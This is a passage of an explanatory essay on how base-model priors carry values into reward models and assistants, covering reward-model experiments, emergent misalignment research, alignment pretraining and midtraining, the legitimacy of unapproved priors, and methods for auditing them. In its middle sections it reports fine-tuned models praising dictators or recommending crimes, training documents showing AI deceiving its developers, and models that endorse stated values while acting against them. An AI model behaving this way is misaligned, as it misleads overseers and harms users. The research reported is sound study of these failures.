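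This places the origin in pretraining, at least for the two small models, but does not narrow it further. The model families differ in their training text and in many other ways, and Christian and colleagues did not look for the texts responsible.

The formula also shows that an assistant can inherit values from two models. The reward model passes on some of its base model's values through r, and the assistant's own starting model contributes others through π₁. A weaker penalty for moving away from the starting model reduces only the second influence.

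### How many comparisons close the gap

Christian and colleagues next trained their own reward models from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same comparisons and settings for both. They trained one pair of models on Skywork, a public set of about 77,000 comparisons, and others on 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from a second set, Unified Feedback. For every model, they used the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss and two passes through the data.

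In the Skywork runs, the researchers saved the models every 1,000 training steps. The gap between Llama and Gemma was widest at the first snapshot and narrowed over the next few, as the Gemma-based model raised its scores for words like "choice" and the Llama-based model raised its scores for words like "families". About a third of the way through training, the gap levelled off without closing.

A likely reason is that few of the comparisons involved a trade-off between agency and communion, so the starting weights still had much influence on which one the reward model favored.

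The source of the comparisons made little difference, but models trained on more of them ended up closer together. Closing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons. That figure applies to two base models and one pair of values, and other combinations could need far more. In a further set of runs, a reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B leaned towards communion even more than the Gemma-based one. Its lean did not shrink during training and may have grown, and a gap between it and the other two models remained after 100,000 comparisons.

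The gap was also striking in an outside group's Llama-based and Gemma-based models, trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. But that group had added a regulariser, an extra loss term that preserves the base model's ability to generate text. In Bayesian terms, this is a stronger prior centred on the base model, so we would expect more of the base model's values to survive. We can't tell how much of the gap the regulariser caused without a matching pair of models trained on the same comparisons without it. The controlled runs can't replace that pair, because they stopped at 106,000 comparisons and used models of only two or three billion parameters.

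### What 50 comparisons can change

At the controlled runs' settings, 50 comparisons cover about three training steps. The gap was still at its widest at the first snapshot, taken after 1,000 steps, or 16,000 comparisons. A reward model fine-tuned directly on 50 comparisons would therefore keep nearly all of its inherited leanings, except on matters those comparisons addressed.

Many personalised reward models fit only a few weights for each user, but they still inherit values from their base model, because the shared scores, φ, come from a network that started as a language model.

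The most important factor is how many of the 50 comparisons concern the trade-off in question. Let w be how much more reward a model gives an answer that favours freedom than an equally good one that favours family. Suppose the Llama-based model starts with a Gaussian prior for w centred on 1 and the Gemma-based model with one centred on −1, both with a standard deviation of 0.4. A user who strongly values freedom makes 50 comparisons, but only two involve this trade-off, and the user chooses freedom in both. The two models still make opposite predictions for the next such pair, with MAP estimates that give the user a 75% chance of preferring freedom according to the Llama-based model and a 31% chance according to the Gemma-based one.

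The Gemma-based model would have changed its prediction after the user gave 13 answers favouring freedom over family. The figure of 100,000 applies to comparisons that nobody chose for the purpose of correcting an inherited value. Far fewer may be enough if someone knows which inherited value to ask about.

### The same pattern in assistants

A study of language models themselves points the same way. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, used a model of polite speech that psychologists had developed for people. Someone has baked a cake, and the speaker, who thinks it deserves one star out of five, has to choose among eight descriptions such as "not amazing". The model treats the speaker as Boltzmann-rational and gives each description the reward

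U = ω₁ × information + ω₂ × kindness + ω₃ × self-presentation

and self-presentation is how well the description conveys the balance of honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project. Murthy and colleagues recorded which descriptions each language model chose and inferred the weights by Bayes' rule with a uniform prior. This is reward learning with a language model in the place of the person.

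Two instruction-tuned models, one from the Qwen family and one from the Llama family, were each trained on two sets of feedback with two training methods, which gave eight combinations. The models' parameters changed most in the first quarter of training. Throughout training, the Qwen models put more weight on information and less on self-presentation than the Llama models. Feedback that emphasises truthfulness also led to more weight on information than feedback that emphasises harmlessness. But the feedback only shifted each model from its own starting point, and the two families did not converge.

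The evidence for a lasting effect is reasonably good, since two groups found it with different measurements. Its size is less clear. All eight models first went through supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers from their feedback set, which may have made the families more alike before measurements began. Each model then had only one pass through the feedback.

The exception was one of the two methods, reinforcement learning on a separate reward model. With this method, the balance that the speaker wants to project ended up similar for both model families and both sets of feedback. The reward model was one of the ten that Christian and colleagues had tested, and it was built on Llama 3. A reward model may therefore pass its own leanings to assistants with a different base.

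### Narrow training with broad effects

In the cases discussed so far, the model kept its inherited values because the feedback barely addressed them. Some researchers make the bolder claim that fine-tuning mostly selects among dispositions the pretrained model already has. If they are right, a few examples could change a model's behavior on topics the examples don't cover.

The best-known evidence is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in general. As Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning language models on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The models sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked about other subjects. This happened in 20% of answers to eight selected questions and in 6% of answers to a broader set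 of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same kind of code as material for a security course.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay published by the AI company Anthropic, explains this. During pretraining, a language model learns to imitate many kinds of characters, and later training shapes one of them, the assistant. Each training example is then evidence about what sort of character the assistant is. Someone who slips security holes into code is more likely than most people to be malicious, so training on such code makes the model more likely to say other things a malicious person would say. The same code is little evidence of malice if it was written for a course, because the writer was doing what the teacher asked.

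In this interpretation, the characters are the hypotheses, and pretraining sets their prior probabilities. If the odds start at 1,000 to 1 against a malicious character, and each piece of insecure code is ten times as likely to come from a malicious character as from a benign one, three examples bring the odds to even. The experiment used 6,000 examples, which is few compared with pretraining but 120 times as many as our user's 50.

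Nadaf tested whether the disposition exists before fine-tuning. He had a 14-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Qwen model process the same responses twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once with one describing the speaker as cautious. The differences in the model's internal activity between the two runs pointed in similar directions for four unrelated subjects. When Nadaf blocked these directions during fine-tuning on harmful advice, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while blocking the same number of random directions changed nothing. Adding the directions to the model without any fine-tuning produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

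This is the most direct support for the idea of selection, but it isn't conclusive. Blocking the directions also prevented the model from learning the narrow task, which may be why it didn't become misaligned. The model had already been instruction-tuned, so the disposition may not have come from pretraining. In Nadaf's own runs with code, the models trained on the security-course version gave at least as many misaligned answers as the others, the opposite of what we would expect if they were inferring the author's intentions.

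Other experiments suggest that the training data do more than select an existing disposition. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to predict which questions it would answer badly afterwards. This explained 20% to 50% of the variation between questions. The rest depended partly on the data, since the same model went wrong on different questions after different fine-tuning sets. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a study of eight models and 13 fine-tuning sets, found that two models with the same rate of misaligned answers can misbehave in entirely different ways. So if examples do select a disposition, the base model must contain several bad ones.

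Emergent misalignment is also less reliable than the early reports suggested. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, both very large. Models usually mastered the narrow task before becoming misaligned, so stopping training early avoided most of the misalignment and kept over 90% of task performance. If a handful of examples were enough to select a character, the broad change should have come early. The delay makes emergent misalignment a poor guide to what 50 examples can do, though it doesn't refute the idea, because gradient descent takes small steps and only roughly resembles Bayes' rule. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect in *An Emergent Mirage* but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the data. For instance, a quick recovery after retraining on good examples largely disappeared once they controlled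 for response length.

### Changing what the model reads first

A cleaner test changes the pretraining text and keeps the later training the same. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 500 billion tokens. For two of the models, about 1% of the text was computer-generated documents about AI systems in difficult situations. The systems behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's, for example by deceiving their developers. A third model was trained on text from which the researchers had removed most discussion of AI.

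The models then chose between a good and a bad action in thousands of short scenarios. The table shows how often they chose the bad one before any further fine-tuning.

| Pretraining text | Scenarios that the added documents covered (%) | Other scenarios (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45 | 40 |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Documents about bad behaviour added | 51 | 40 |
| Documents about good behaviour added | 9 | 6 |

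The first column alone would be weak evidence, because there were nearly 3,000 documents of each kind for every scenario. But the documents about good behaviour helped just as much in scenarios they did not cover. All the models then received the same fine-tuning, on about two million conversations and 270,000 comparisons. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about good behaviour still chose the bad action less often, 9% of the time compared with 34% for the model trained on unchanged text.

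This supports the view that pretraining sets a prior that ordinary feedback only partly replaces. One result doesn't fit that view: after fine-tuning, the model pretrained on text about bad behaviour did better than the model pretrained on unchanged text. Tice and colleagues suggest that more exposure to bad behaviour makes a model easier to train out of it. If so, we can't predict a model's final values just from the balance of good and bad examples in its pretraining text. The documents about good behaviour also didn't protect against emergent misalignment.

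Developers can get a similar effect by adding documents at the end of pretraining, a stage called midtraining. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a Model Spec, which describes how a developer wants its model to behave. Two models with identical fine-tuning could then adopt different values, depending on which specification their documents described.

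*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock et al., 2026) measured how much feedback it takes to undo inherited values. Its models assigned crews to trading ships in an invented world. Some were midtrained on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a fair-minded charter, and others on as many about dispatchers who maximise profit. All of them then learned the job from 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the first group followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose profit 92% of the time. The examples fitted both motives equally well, so the difference came from midtraining.

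The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with cases in which the motives conflicted and the right answer went against the midtraining. The first group now followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the second chose profit 46% of the time. So 164 examples that directly addressed the conflict had more effect than thousands of ambiguous ones, which fits the idea that Christian and colleagues needed 100,000 comparisons mainly because so few were relevant. But values that a model has absorbed from all of its pretraining text may be harder to shift than this prior, which was newly added and concerned an invented world.

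The type of later training matters too. Baines and colleagues found that a charter learned in midtraining had much less influence after reinforcement learning without written reasoning than after supervised fine-tuning. They also report that published evidence is divided. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues found that training on documents about an AI's constitution, a statement of its intended values, had effects that could survive reinforcement learning. But researchers at OpenAI found that such effects tend to disappear when a model is trained to reason.

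The models' answers in conversation were a poor guide to which motive determined their choices. After the 164 conflicting examples, the models that had read about the charter now usually chose profit, but they still described the charter correctly and endorsed it about as often as before.

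## Whether anyone has approved the values in a prior

When a user's comparisons barely involve freedom or family, a reward model's prediction of which the user would choose depends largely on whether the developer started from Llama or Gemma. Developers generally pick a base model for its size, cost or test scores, so if their choice also determines whether the product favours freedom or family, it does so as a side effect.

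The charge against such priors has four premises:

1. When feedback is scarce, the prior determines the learner's answer to any question that the feedback doesn't address.
2. Some of these questions are contested, meaning that thoughtful people answer them differently.
3. The people who picked the features, training tasks, annotators or pretraining text did not pick them as answers to those questions.
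4. A learner should not act on an answer to a contested question about values unless someone entitled to approve that answer has approved it.

If all four are true, learners with little feedback often act on values that they should not be acting on.

### How far the premises hold

The premise about scarce feedback follows from Bayes' rule, which is why three tidy-ups in empty rooms taught the robot nothing about breakages.

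Many of the questions a prior answers are uncontested. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he doesn't know, would not want a scorpion in his bedroom tonight. A prior that supplies this answer hardly needs anyone's approval. Approval matters more when people disagree about the answer, such as whether a robot should clear away a child's half-built tower, or how an assistant should advise someone torn between a career and their parents. *Justice After Identity* (2026) argues that the phrase "human values" hides such disagreements, which exist within cultures as well as between them. A system can reflect the majority's values and still place serious burdens on minorities.

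Whether anyone chose the values in a prior depends on the kind of prior. A designer who sets a penalty of 50 points for breakages has thought about breakages, but may never have thought about frightened cats, which then get a weight of zero. Some developers now write training documents to give a model particular values. Other assumptions are adopted by default, including the model of how humans make choices. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) traces the practice of training on preferences to revealed preference theory, an idea from economics that people's choices show what they value. It says that AI researchers largely adopted this theory without considering alternatives. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) also says that researchers often take the theory for granted.

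A default can do harm even when it looks purely technical. Sterkenburg's *Values in Machine Learning* gives an example from the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson, in which a sleeping drug reached the market after trials that ignored differences between men's and women's metabolism, and women took doses that were too high. Treating the male body as the standard case made the analysis simpler, but it meant that any error would harm women.

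Sterkenburg also distinguishes motivating reasons, for which someone actually does something, from justifying reasons, which support the claim that they ought to do it. A politician who owns a nursing home might vote for better care of the elderly to make money, although there is also a good justification for the vote. A developer who picks Gemma because it runs on cheap hardware has a respectable motivating reason, but that doesn't answer the charge that nobody has a justifying reason for the lean towards family that comes with the model.

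The premise about approval is a moral claim, and it is too strong. A robot that uses its guess about the tower to decide what to ask the owner needs less approval than one that takes the tower apart. The premise would be more plausible if it required more approval when a wrong guess would do more harm or the harm would be harder to undo.

### Replies to the charge

Defenders of these priors can reply that every learner needs one. Johnson, in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, argues that data never settle a general conclusion without further assumptions, and that justifying those assumptions is likely to involve social and ethical considerations. Dotan (2020), in *Theory Choice, Non-epistemic Values, and Machine Learning*, reaches a similar conclusion from the "no free lunch" theorem, under which all learning methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. She argues that accuracy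 alone therefore can't favour one theory over another, and that the natural way to choose is by values that are not about truth. But the theorem's average gives every problem equal weight, and we usually know something about the problem we face. Sterkenburg thinks such arguments are too hasty, because designers often have good reasons to expect an assumption to lead to true conclusions. But he agrees that turning those reasons into a working program always involves value judgments.

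This reply defeats an objection to using any prior, but the objection here is to particular priors. A developer who has to use some prior can still choose one other than the prior that comes with Gemma. If developers can't avoid choosing values, they have more reason to examine the choice, so the reply mostly restates the premise that a prior contains answers to contested questions.

Another reply is that people also read one another through assumptions nobody has approved. For example, a friend who books a restaurant for us guesses what we would like without anyone authorising the guess. This answers the objection for everyday matters, and it shows that requiring approval for every inference would be absurd. But a friend's bad guess affects one dinner, and another friend would guess differently, whereas a widely used reward model infers the same preferences for everyone who gives it the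 same answers. We can also ask a friend why they chose the restaurant, while an ordinary reward model outputs only a score.

A third reply is that feedback can correct a prior, which is true if someone asks the right questions. A few relevant answers may then be enough. But suppose a prior leans the wrong way on 200 contested questions and each takes five answers to correct. A user who gives 50 answers can correct only ten, and only if someone knows which ten to ask about. Until the other 190 are corrected, the learner acts on the wrong assumptions about them. Feedback about behaviour also can't replace the normative assumptions needed to tell a person's values from their mistakes.

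The strongest reply is that a prior drawn from many people's writing may represent people better than one designer's list. A list of ten features reflects only what occurred to the designer, while pretraining text has the advantage of drawing on millions of people.

Llama and Gemma both learned from enormous amounts of text, yet they lean toward different values, so training on text doesn't single out one prior. Text also doesn't represent everyone equally. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German doctors, notes a similar problem with software that predicts what unconscious patients would want. Such software has limits for patients whose wishes are atypical for their age or gender, or whom the training data represent poorly because of migration or culture. Even a perfectly representative prior would only show how common a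 view is. According to *Justice After Identity*, preferences are evidence about how an AI system should behave but not the final standard, because what most people prefer may conflict with individual liberty or the protection of minorities.

### Accuracy and legitimacy

A prior can accurately describe what people want and still not be legitimate to act on. Medical ethicists have examined this difference closely, because an incapacitated patient is the extreme case of scarce feedback. In *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, Funer and Hempeler (2026) report that between a quarter and a third of hospitalised adults lack the capacity to decide when they face important medical decisions. Someone else then has to decide for them, and in hypothetical treatment scenarios, relatives and other surrogates misjudge what the person would want about a third of the time.

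In 2014 the ethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed predicting a patient's wishes statistically, using surveys that link treatment preferences to characteristics such as age, education and religion. Earp and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, suggest personalizing this by fine-tuning a language model on the patient's own emails, blog posts and medical records. This "digital psychological twin" could then predict which treatment the patient would choose.

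If the only aim is to get the right answer, the more accurate predictor should take precedence, even over the family. Critics reply that the method matters too. Some argue that a prediction should use only information that the patient would accept as relevant to their preferences, or at least would not reject. Earp and colleagues think that their predictor meets this standard better than one based on demographic groups. The standard also applies to reward models. A user might accept a prediction based on their own past choices but resent the same prediction based on their age and postcode, even if both methods were equally accurate.

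Funer and Hempeler argue that a patient's own earlier instructions should take priority over any prediction, however accurate. They draw on the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who say that such instructions are "performative, not merely evidentiary". A patient who refuses a treatment in writing is making a decision, and a model's prediction of that refusal is only evidence of what the patient would decide. Earp and colleagues accept that respecting autonomy involves more than satisfying preferences, and also rank explicit instructions above predictions.

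Accuracy and legitimacy can therefore each exist without the other. A predictor might be right about nine patients in ten without having the authority of a patient's own choice. Instructions a patient gave ten years ago might still have that authority, even if they are a poor guide to what the patient would say today.

Rid and Wendler described three roles for a predictor. It could inform a discussion, serve as a weak default that applies unless the surrogate objects, or serve as a strong default that gives way only to compelling reasons. These roles suggest how to treat a prior that is accurate but that nobody has approved. Given a prior about half-built towers, the household robot could ask the owner, or announce a plan and wait for an objection. It should need much better grounds to clear the tower away while the owner is out.

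Some writers doubt that people's preferences should be the standard, even when a learner infers them correctly. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues that coherent and locally legitimate preferences often push societies towards dysfunction. It proposes a minimum standard based on what people want from AI when they reflect, such as accurate answers instead of flattering ones. This standard would be a prior that overrides some users' feedback, so someone would have to approve it too.

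### Stating the assumptions openly

Armstrong, who helped prove that behaviour alone cannot separate values from mistakes, proposes also using judgments that people already share. In *Humans interpreting humans*, he points out that almost everyone interprets certain behaviour the same way. If someone turns red, shouts at you and punches you, they are probably angry with you. If someone is drunk, they are worse at carrying out long-term plans. The person concerned would usually agree. Armstrong explains this agreement by arguing that people use the same mental machinery to assess one another, and often to assess themselves.

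Armstrong turns this into an explicit normative assumption that one person's model of another's preferences and rationality is informative about what they actually are. In the vase example, most onlookers would say that an owner who clips the vase and swears has made a mistake. The assumption lets the robot count their opinion as evidence, which it could not get from the owner's movements alone.

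Armstrong adds that researchers already do something like this without saying so. They choose scenarios and adjust their models until the simulated person seems human. He does not object to this, but wants them to admit that they are projecting their own ideas of human rationality.

How much this method can settle depends on how much people agree. Armstrong compares three things that might change what someone pays for chocolates: a number they have just heard, the taste, and the seller's rudeness. Nearly everyone calls the effect of the number a bias and the effect of the taste a preference, but he expects people to disagree about the rudeness. Shared judgments would therefore settle the first two cases but not the third.

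An experiment on a related kind of judgment suggests that such disagreement can be systematic. In *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, Lee and Feldman (2025) asked 803 Americans about imaginary people who had changed their behaviour or beliefs. Participants rated how much each change came from the person's "true self" on a nine-point scale.

| Participants | Changes in a liberal direction | Changes in a conservative direction |
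|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| Conservatives | 5.57 | 6.63 |

Liberals and conservatives both tended to see the changes that fitted their own politics as more authentic. A learner that used such judgments to decide what a person really wants would get different answers from the two groups. Participants didn't judge which actions were mistakes, so the study is only indirect evidence against Armstrong's assumption.

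People can also agree on an assumption that is wrong. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (2024) cites psychological research showing that we expect other people to be more rational than they are. If the robot learned from onlookers who share this error, it would treat too many accidents as choices.

Armstrong goes further in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, where he argues that a person's preferences are an interpretation people instinctively apply to one another, not a fact about the world. In his view, an AI with every video feed and perfect predictions of human behaviour could still conclude that people are fully rational without being wrong. A commenter, Veedrac, objected that some things really are hotter than others, even though we can put temperature on many different numerical scales. Similarly, there may be a fact about whether someone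 prefers happiness to agony, even if there are many ways to write down their preferences. Armstrong replied that preferences in a subjective sense are enough for his purposes, provided that the AI learns to interpret people as we do.

If Veedrac is right, shared judgments are evidence about some further fact, so they could be wrong and better evidence could correct them. If Armstrong is right, no such fact exists to settle a disagreement between two groups of judges, so it matters even more who the judges are. On either view, stating the assumption openly answers the complaint that nobody has examined it, but doesn't show that the people it affects would approve of it.

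### Learning a prior that people can read

Christiano proposed remedying the unsuitable priors of neural networks by having people supply the prior, which he called "learning the prior". *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, by his collaborator Beth Barnes, explains a simplified version with photographs of dogs. Every husky in the labelled photographs is standing on snow, but some huskies in the new ones are on grass. A network may learn that white pixels at the bottom of a picture mean "husky", because this rule fits the labelled photographs perfectly. A person would find it far more plausible that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf.

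The method searches for a background text, Z, that maximises

log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, Z)

Here xᵢ is a question in the existing data, such as a photograph, and yᵢ is its known answer. People compare candidate texts for plausibility, which gives Prior(Z), and judge how likely each answer would be if the text were true, which gives P(yᵢ | xᵢ, Z). The search covers far more texts than people could assess, so networks learn to imitate both kinds of judgment, and people keep supplying new judgments as the search continues. People then use the best text to answer a random sample of the new questions, and a final network learns to imitate those answers and answers the rest.

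The same method could help the robot decide what to do about the child's tower. Suppose nine of the owner's ten instructions were to put a loose object away, and one was to leave an unfinished jigsaw on the floor. The first text, "put everything away", gives each of the nine instructions a probability of 90% and the jigsaw instruction 10%. The second, "put things away unless someone is still using them", also gives each of the nine 90%, but gives the jigsaw instruction 80%. The third lists the ten objects with the correct instruction for each, so it gives every instruction a probability of 100%. The judges give the first two texts prior probabilities of 30% and 20%, but assign a prior of one in a million to the third because they find it absurd as an account of what anyone wants.

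| Background text Z | Log prior | Log likelihood | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put everything away | −1.20 | −3.25 | −4.45 |
| Put things away unless someone is still using them | −1.61 | −1.17 | −2.78 |
| A list of the ten objects and instructions | −13.82 | 0 | −13.82 |

The text about things still in use has the highest total. People who read it would say the robot should leave the tower standing, and the owner can also read it and object.

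Without the jigsaw, "put everything away" would win with a score of −2.15 against −2.56, and the tower would be put away. If the judges had given that text a prior of 5% instead of 30%, it would have lost. The choice of judges can therefore determine the answer to a contested question, just as the choice of a base model can. But the judges know what they are judging, so this method goes further towards answering the objection than any prior hidden in a network's weights.

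The judges must score candidate accounts of what someone wants, because that is what a prior does. Some proposals for "ethical priors" would instead train a network on examples of respectful and disrespectful behaviour. But a label such as "knocking down the tower was disrespectful" is a judgement about a situation, so it is one more piece of feedback. It doesn't determine which reward function to favour when several fit all the labels, or how to allow for wrong labels.

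Barnes describes the method as a research proposal rather than an algorithm, and it has serious problems. Searching through long texts is hard because no gradient shows which changes would improve them. Some knowledge may also be hard to put into words. A text containing everything a vision network knows about images would be extremely long. Barnes suggests that Z could instead be a neural network with written notes on what its parts do, but someone would have to check that a part labelled "husky" doesn't actually detect snow.

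Human understanding is another limit, because if people have to judge Z and use it, the predictions can only be as good as those of people who have read it. This limit matters less for the tower than for decisions whose consequences nobody fully understands. Christiano hoped that AI systems could help by debating what a long text implies, or by breaking it into pieces small enough for a person to assess.

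The networks that imitate people also have priors, so the original problem might return. Christiano answers that the final network only has to handle questions drawn at random from the same pool as the ones people answered. It never has to extend a rule from snow to grass, because people have already done that. This greatly reduces the influence of the network's prior but doesn't remove it. Suppose people answer N questions, the network answers another 10N, and on average one in every 10N of the network's answers is disastrous. There is about a 90% chance that a test of N questions would turn up no disastrous answers, and a 63% chance that the 10N answers would include at least one. Christiano accepts that the method limits only the average error, and that rare failures need a separate solution.

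### Predicting values from a person's other values

De Font-Reaulx proposes getting more of the answers from the person concerned. He starts from what he calls the value generalisation problem, which is that people care about far more than they get a chance to show. For example, he has never run away from a scorpion, but he would prefer not to find one in his bedroom. Statistics from other people can fill some of these gaps, as when Spotify predicts which unfamiliar bands a listener will like. They work less well for highly personal situations, and they contain no precedents for new technologies or disasters that have never happened.

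His solution relies on the fact that people value many things as a means to something else. He writes the value of an outcome o as

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

where r(o) is the value of o in itself. Impact(o, xᵢ) is how much the person expects o to change the expected value of a further outcome xᵢ. In his example, Miriam gets vaccinated because she doesn't want flu. Suppose that flu is worth −100 to her, staying well is worth 0, and she believes that the vaccine cuts her risk from 10% to 4%. If she doesn't value vaccination in itself, being vaccinated is worth −4 − (−10) = 6 to her. If she were immune anyway, it would be worth nothing.

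A learner that sees Miriam get the vaccine can also reason backwards and infer that she wants to avoid flu. It can then predict that she would rather not share an office with a sick colleague. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning might instead conclude that being vaccinated is rewarding in itself. It would then have no basis for the prediction about the colleague, and might offer her another dose the next day.

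This approach helps with legitimacy as well as accuracy. The learner can explain its prediction to Miriam by pointing to something she already cares about, and she can reject the explanation. But the method still needs a prior over her basic values and her beliefs. If Miriam thinks the vaccine raises her risk to 12%, the same formula gives the vaccine a value of −2, so a learner that assumes she shares its medical knowledge will get the sign wrong.

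De Font-Reaulx gives a philosophical argument, supported by research on how the brain computes value, but doesn't test a learner. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* questions the kind of model he relies on. It argues that people's reasoning is limited, that some of their values have no common scale, and that they construct some preferences only when they need them. For example, someone who has never had to choose between freedom and family may have no settled trade-off between them for a learner to discover.

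Even if an AI knew all of a person's reasons, it would still have to decide which to act on. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of someone who smokes only because they wrongly believe that it hardly affects their health. An AI could help them get cigarettes, or it could act on what they would want if they knew the facts. The person wants both to smoke and to be healthy, so a more accurate account of their wishes can't settle which one the AI should act on. The AI could also tell them about the risk and ask again, leaving the choice to them.

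## How to audit a prior over values

People need to know what values a prior contains before they can approve or reject them. An audit should show which answers the prior favours on contested questions, how strongly it favours them, and how much feedback a user would need to give to change them. Most audits start with a list of these questions, such as whether a household robot should clear away a child's half-built tower, or whether an assistant should advise someone to put a career before their parents.

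### Reading the prior out

If the prior is an explicit distribution, the auditor can run a prior predictive check. A program draws a reward function from the prior, uses the human choice model to simulate how a person with that reward function would answer each question, and repeats this a thousand times. The resulting table of answers from a thousand imaginary people is much easier to judge than a list of means and variances.

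Suppose the robot's prior for the weight on breakages is a Gaussian centred on zero with a standard deviation of 10. The auditor compares the straight path, which breaks the vase, with the detour, which takes four seconds longer. About 655 of the 1,000 imaginary owners would rather lose the vase than wait four seconds. No designer would accept that implication, but it is easy to overlook in the formula.

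The check also shows that a designer who widens the prior to avoid taking sides is assuming that most people hold extreme views. Suppose two pieces of advice differ by one point on a single feature, and the weight on that feature has the same Gaussian prior. Then 77% of the imaginary users would pick their preferred side more than 95% of the time. With a standard deviation of 1, only 0.3% would.

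A reward model built from a language model has no formula for its prior, but the auditor can have it score pairs of answers to each contested question before a new user gives any feedback. Exhaustive token search similarly scores every one-word answer. These scores show which side the model favours, but not how easily feedback would change that.

For language models that answer in words, *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) adapts a method that psychologists use with people. In one test, Zhu and Griffiths told GPT-4 the age of a man met at random and asked how long he would live. They then drew a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan and repeated the question. They ran 100 chains of 12 steps each and treated the final answers as samples from GPT-4's prior.

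The chain converges to the prior because of how the two steps fit together. Let h be the model's answer and d the data it sees. If h is a draw from the prior p(h), and the program draws d from p(d | h), then the next answer comes from the posterior p(h | d). Averaged over all the data that might turn up, the posterior is the prior:

Σ p(h | d) p(d) = p(h), summing over d

A chain that reaches the prior therefore stays there. Each step also loses some information about where the chain started, so chains with different starting points end up in the same place.

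For example, suppose a model assigns an owner an 80% chance of being careful and a 20% chance of being in a hurry, and assumes that one answer identifies the owner's type correctly 80% of the time. A chain that starts at "in a hurry" has a 59% chance of being at "careful" after one step, 74% after two and 79% after three, and this probability settles at 80%.

This works only if the model samples its guesses in proportion to their posterior probability. If it always chose the most probable guess, and its prior were that 90% of owners are careful, no single contrary answer would change its guess, and the chain would settle at 100%. The program also has to generate data from the same likelihood the model uses. If the model in the first example treated answers as 95% reliable while the program made them 80% reliable, the chain would settle at 66% instead of 80%.

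Zhu and Griffiths tested the method on questions for which psychologists had already measured people's priors, such as the running times of films and the strength of causes. The chains settled after 1 to 11 steps, and GPT-4's priors mostly resembled people's. They differed on the reigns of the pharaohs, which people tend to overestimate and GPT-4 estimated more accurately. In the questions about causes, the recovered prior predicted GPT-4's other judgments slightly better than a uniform prior did on three of four measures, which is modest evidence that the method found the prior GPT-4 was using.

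None of these questions concerned values, but an auditor could easily adapt one of the tests. GPT-4 was given the results of ten coin flips and estimated how many of the next 100 would be heads. The auditor could instead show a model ten choices by one owner and ask how many of the next 100 would leave unfinished things standing. For coins, GPT-4's prior was concentrated near 0% and 100%, as people's is. Under a similar prior over an owner's choices, most owners would almost always choose the same way.

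The result of an audit may also depend on the context in which the auditor questions the model. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that a model's deployment context changes its preferences far more than rewording a question or reordering the options. The changes were concentrated in subjective decisions, such as those about fairness between groups or trade-offs between harms. A neutral prompt produced a distinct set of preferences rather than an average of the others, so an auditor has to measure the prior in the setting where people will use the model.

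### Comparing the stated prior with the one in use

An auditor can also ask a language model for its prior, but the answer may not match the prior the model uses. Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2025) tested this in *AutoElicit* on medical predictions, such as whether someone with dementia had a urinary tract infection. They asked GPT-3.5 how much each symptom or measurement should count, as a mean and a standard deviation, using 100 different wordings, and combined the replies into a single stated prior.

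To find the prior GPT-3.5 actually used, they gave it invented patients and asked for predictions without showing it any real cases. They then found the weights that best reproduced each batch of predictions. On a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (the maximum difference), the stated and used priors were between 0.15 and 0.39 apart on the five medical data sets. The used weights were often close to zero, so the predictions seemed to draw on less knowledge of the diseases than the stated prior contained.

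Capstick and colleagues then showed GPT-3.5 real cases and checked whether its predictions changed as Bayes' rule required. They could make this comparison reliably on only two data sets, and the changes matched Bayes' rule for diabetes but not for heart disease. Iterated in-context learning relies on the model updating in this way, so its results may be unreliable too. Newer models may be more consistent, but an auditor would have to check.

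A developer can avoid the problem by taking the stated prior out of the language model and applying Bayes' rule to it in a separate program, as OPEN does for news articles. The separate program then uses the stated prior. In the dementia study, a simple model with this kind of prior reached its best accuracy more than six months earlier than one with an uninformative prior.

An auditor can compare the values a model endorses with the choices it makes. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) had models choose between two actions in everyday dilemmas, then asked them again after naming the values behind each action. Larger models and models that had been through alignment training usually changed their decisions less often, though alignment training did not have this effect on Llama 3 8B.

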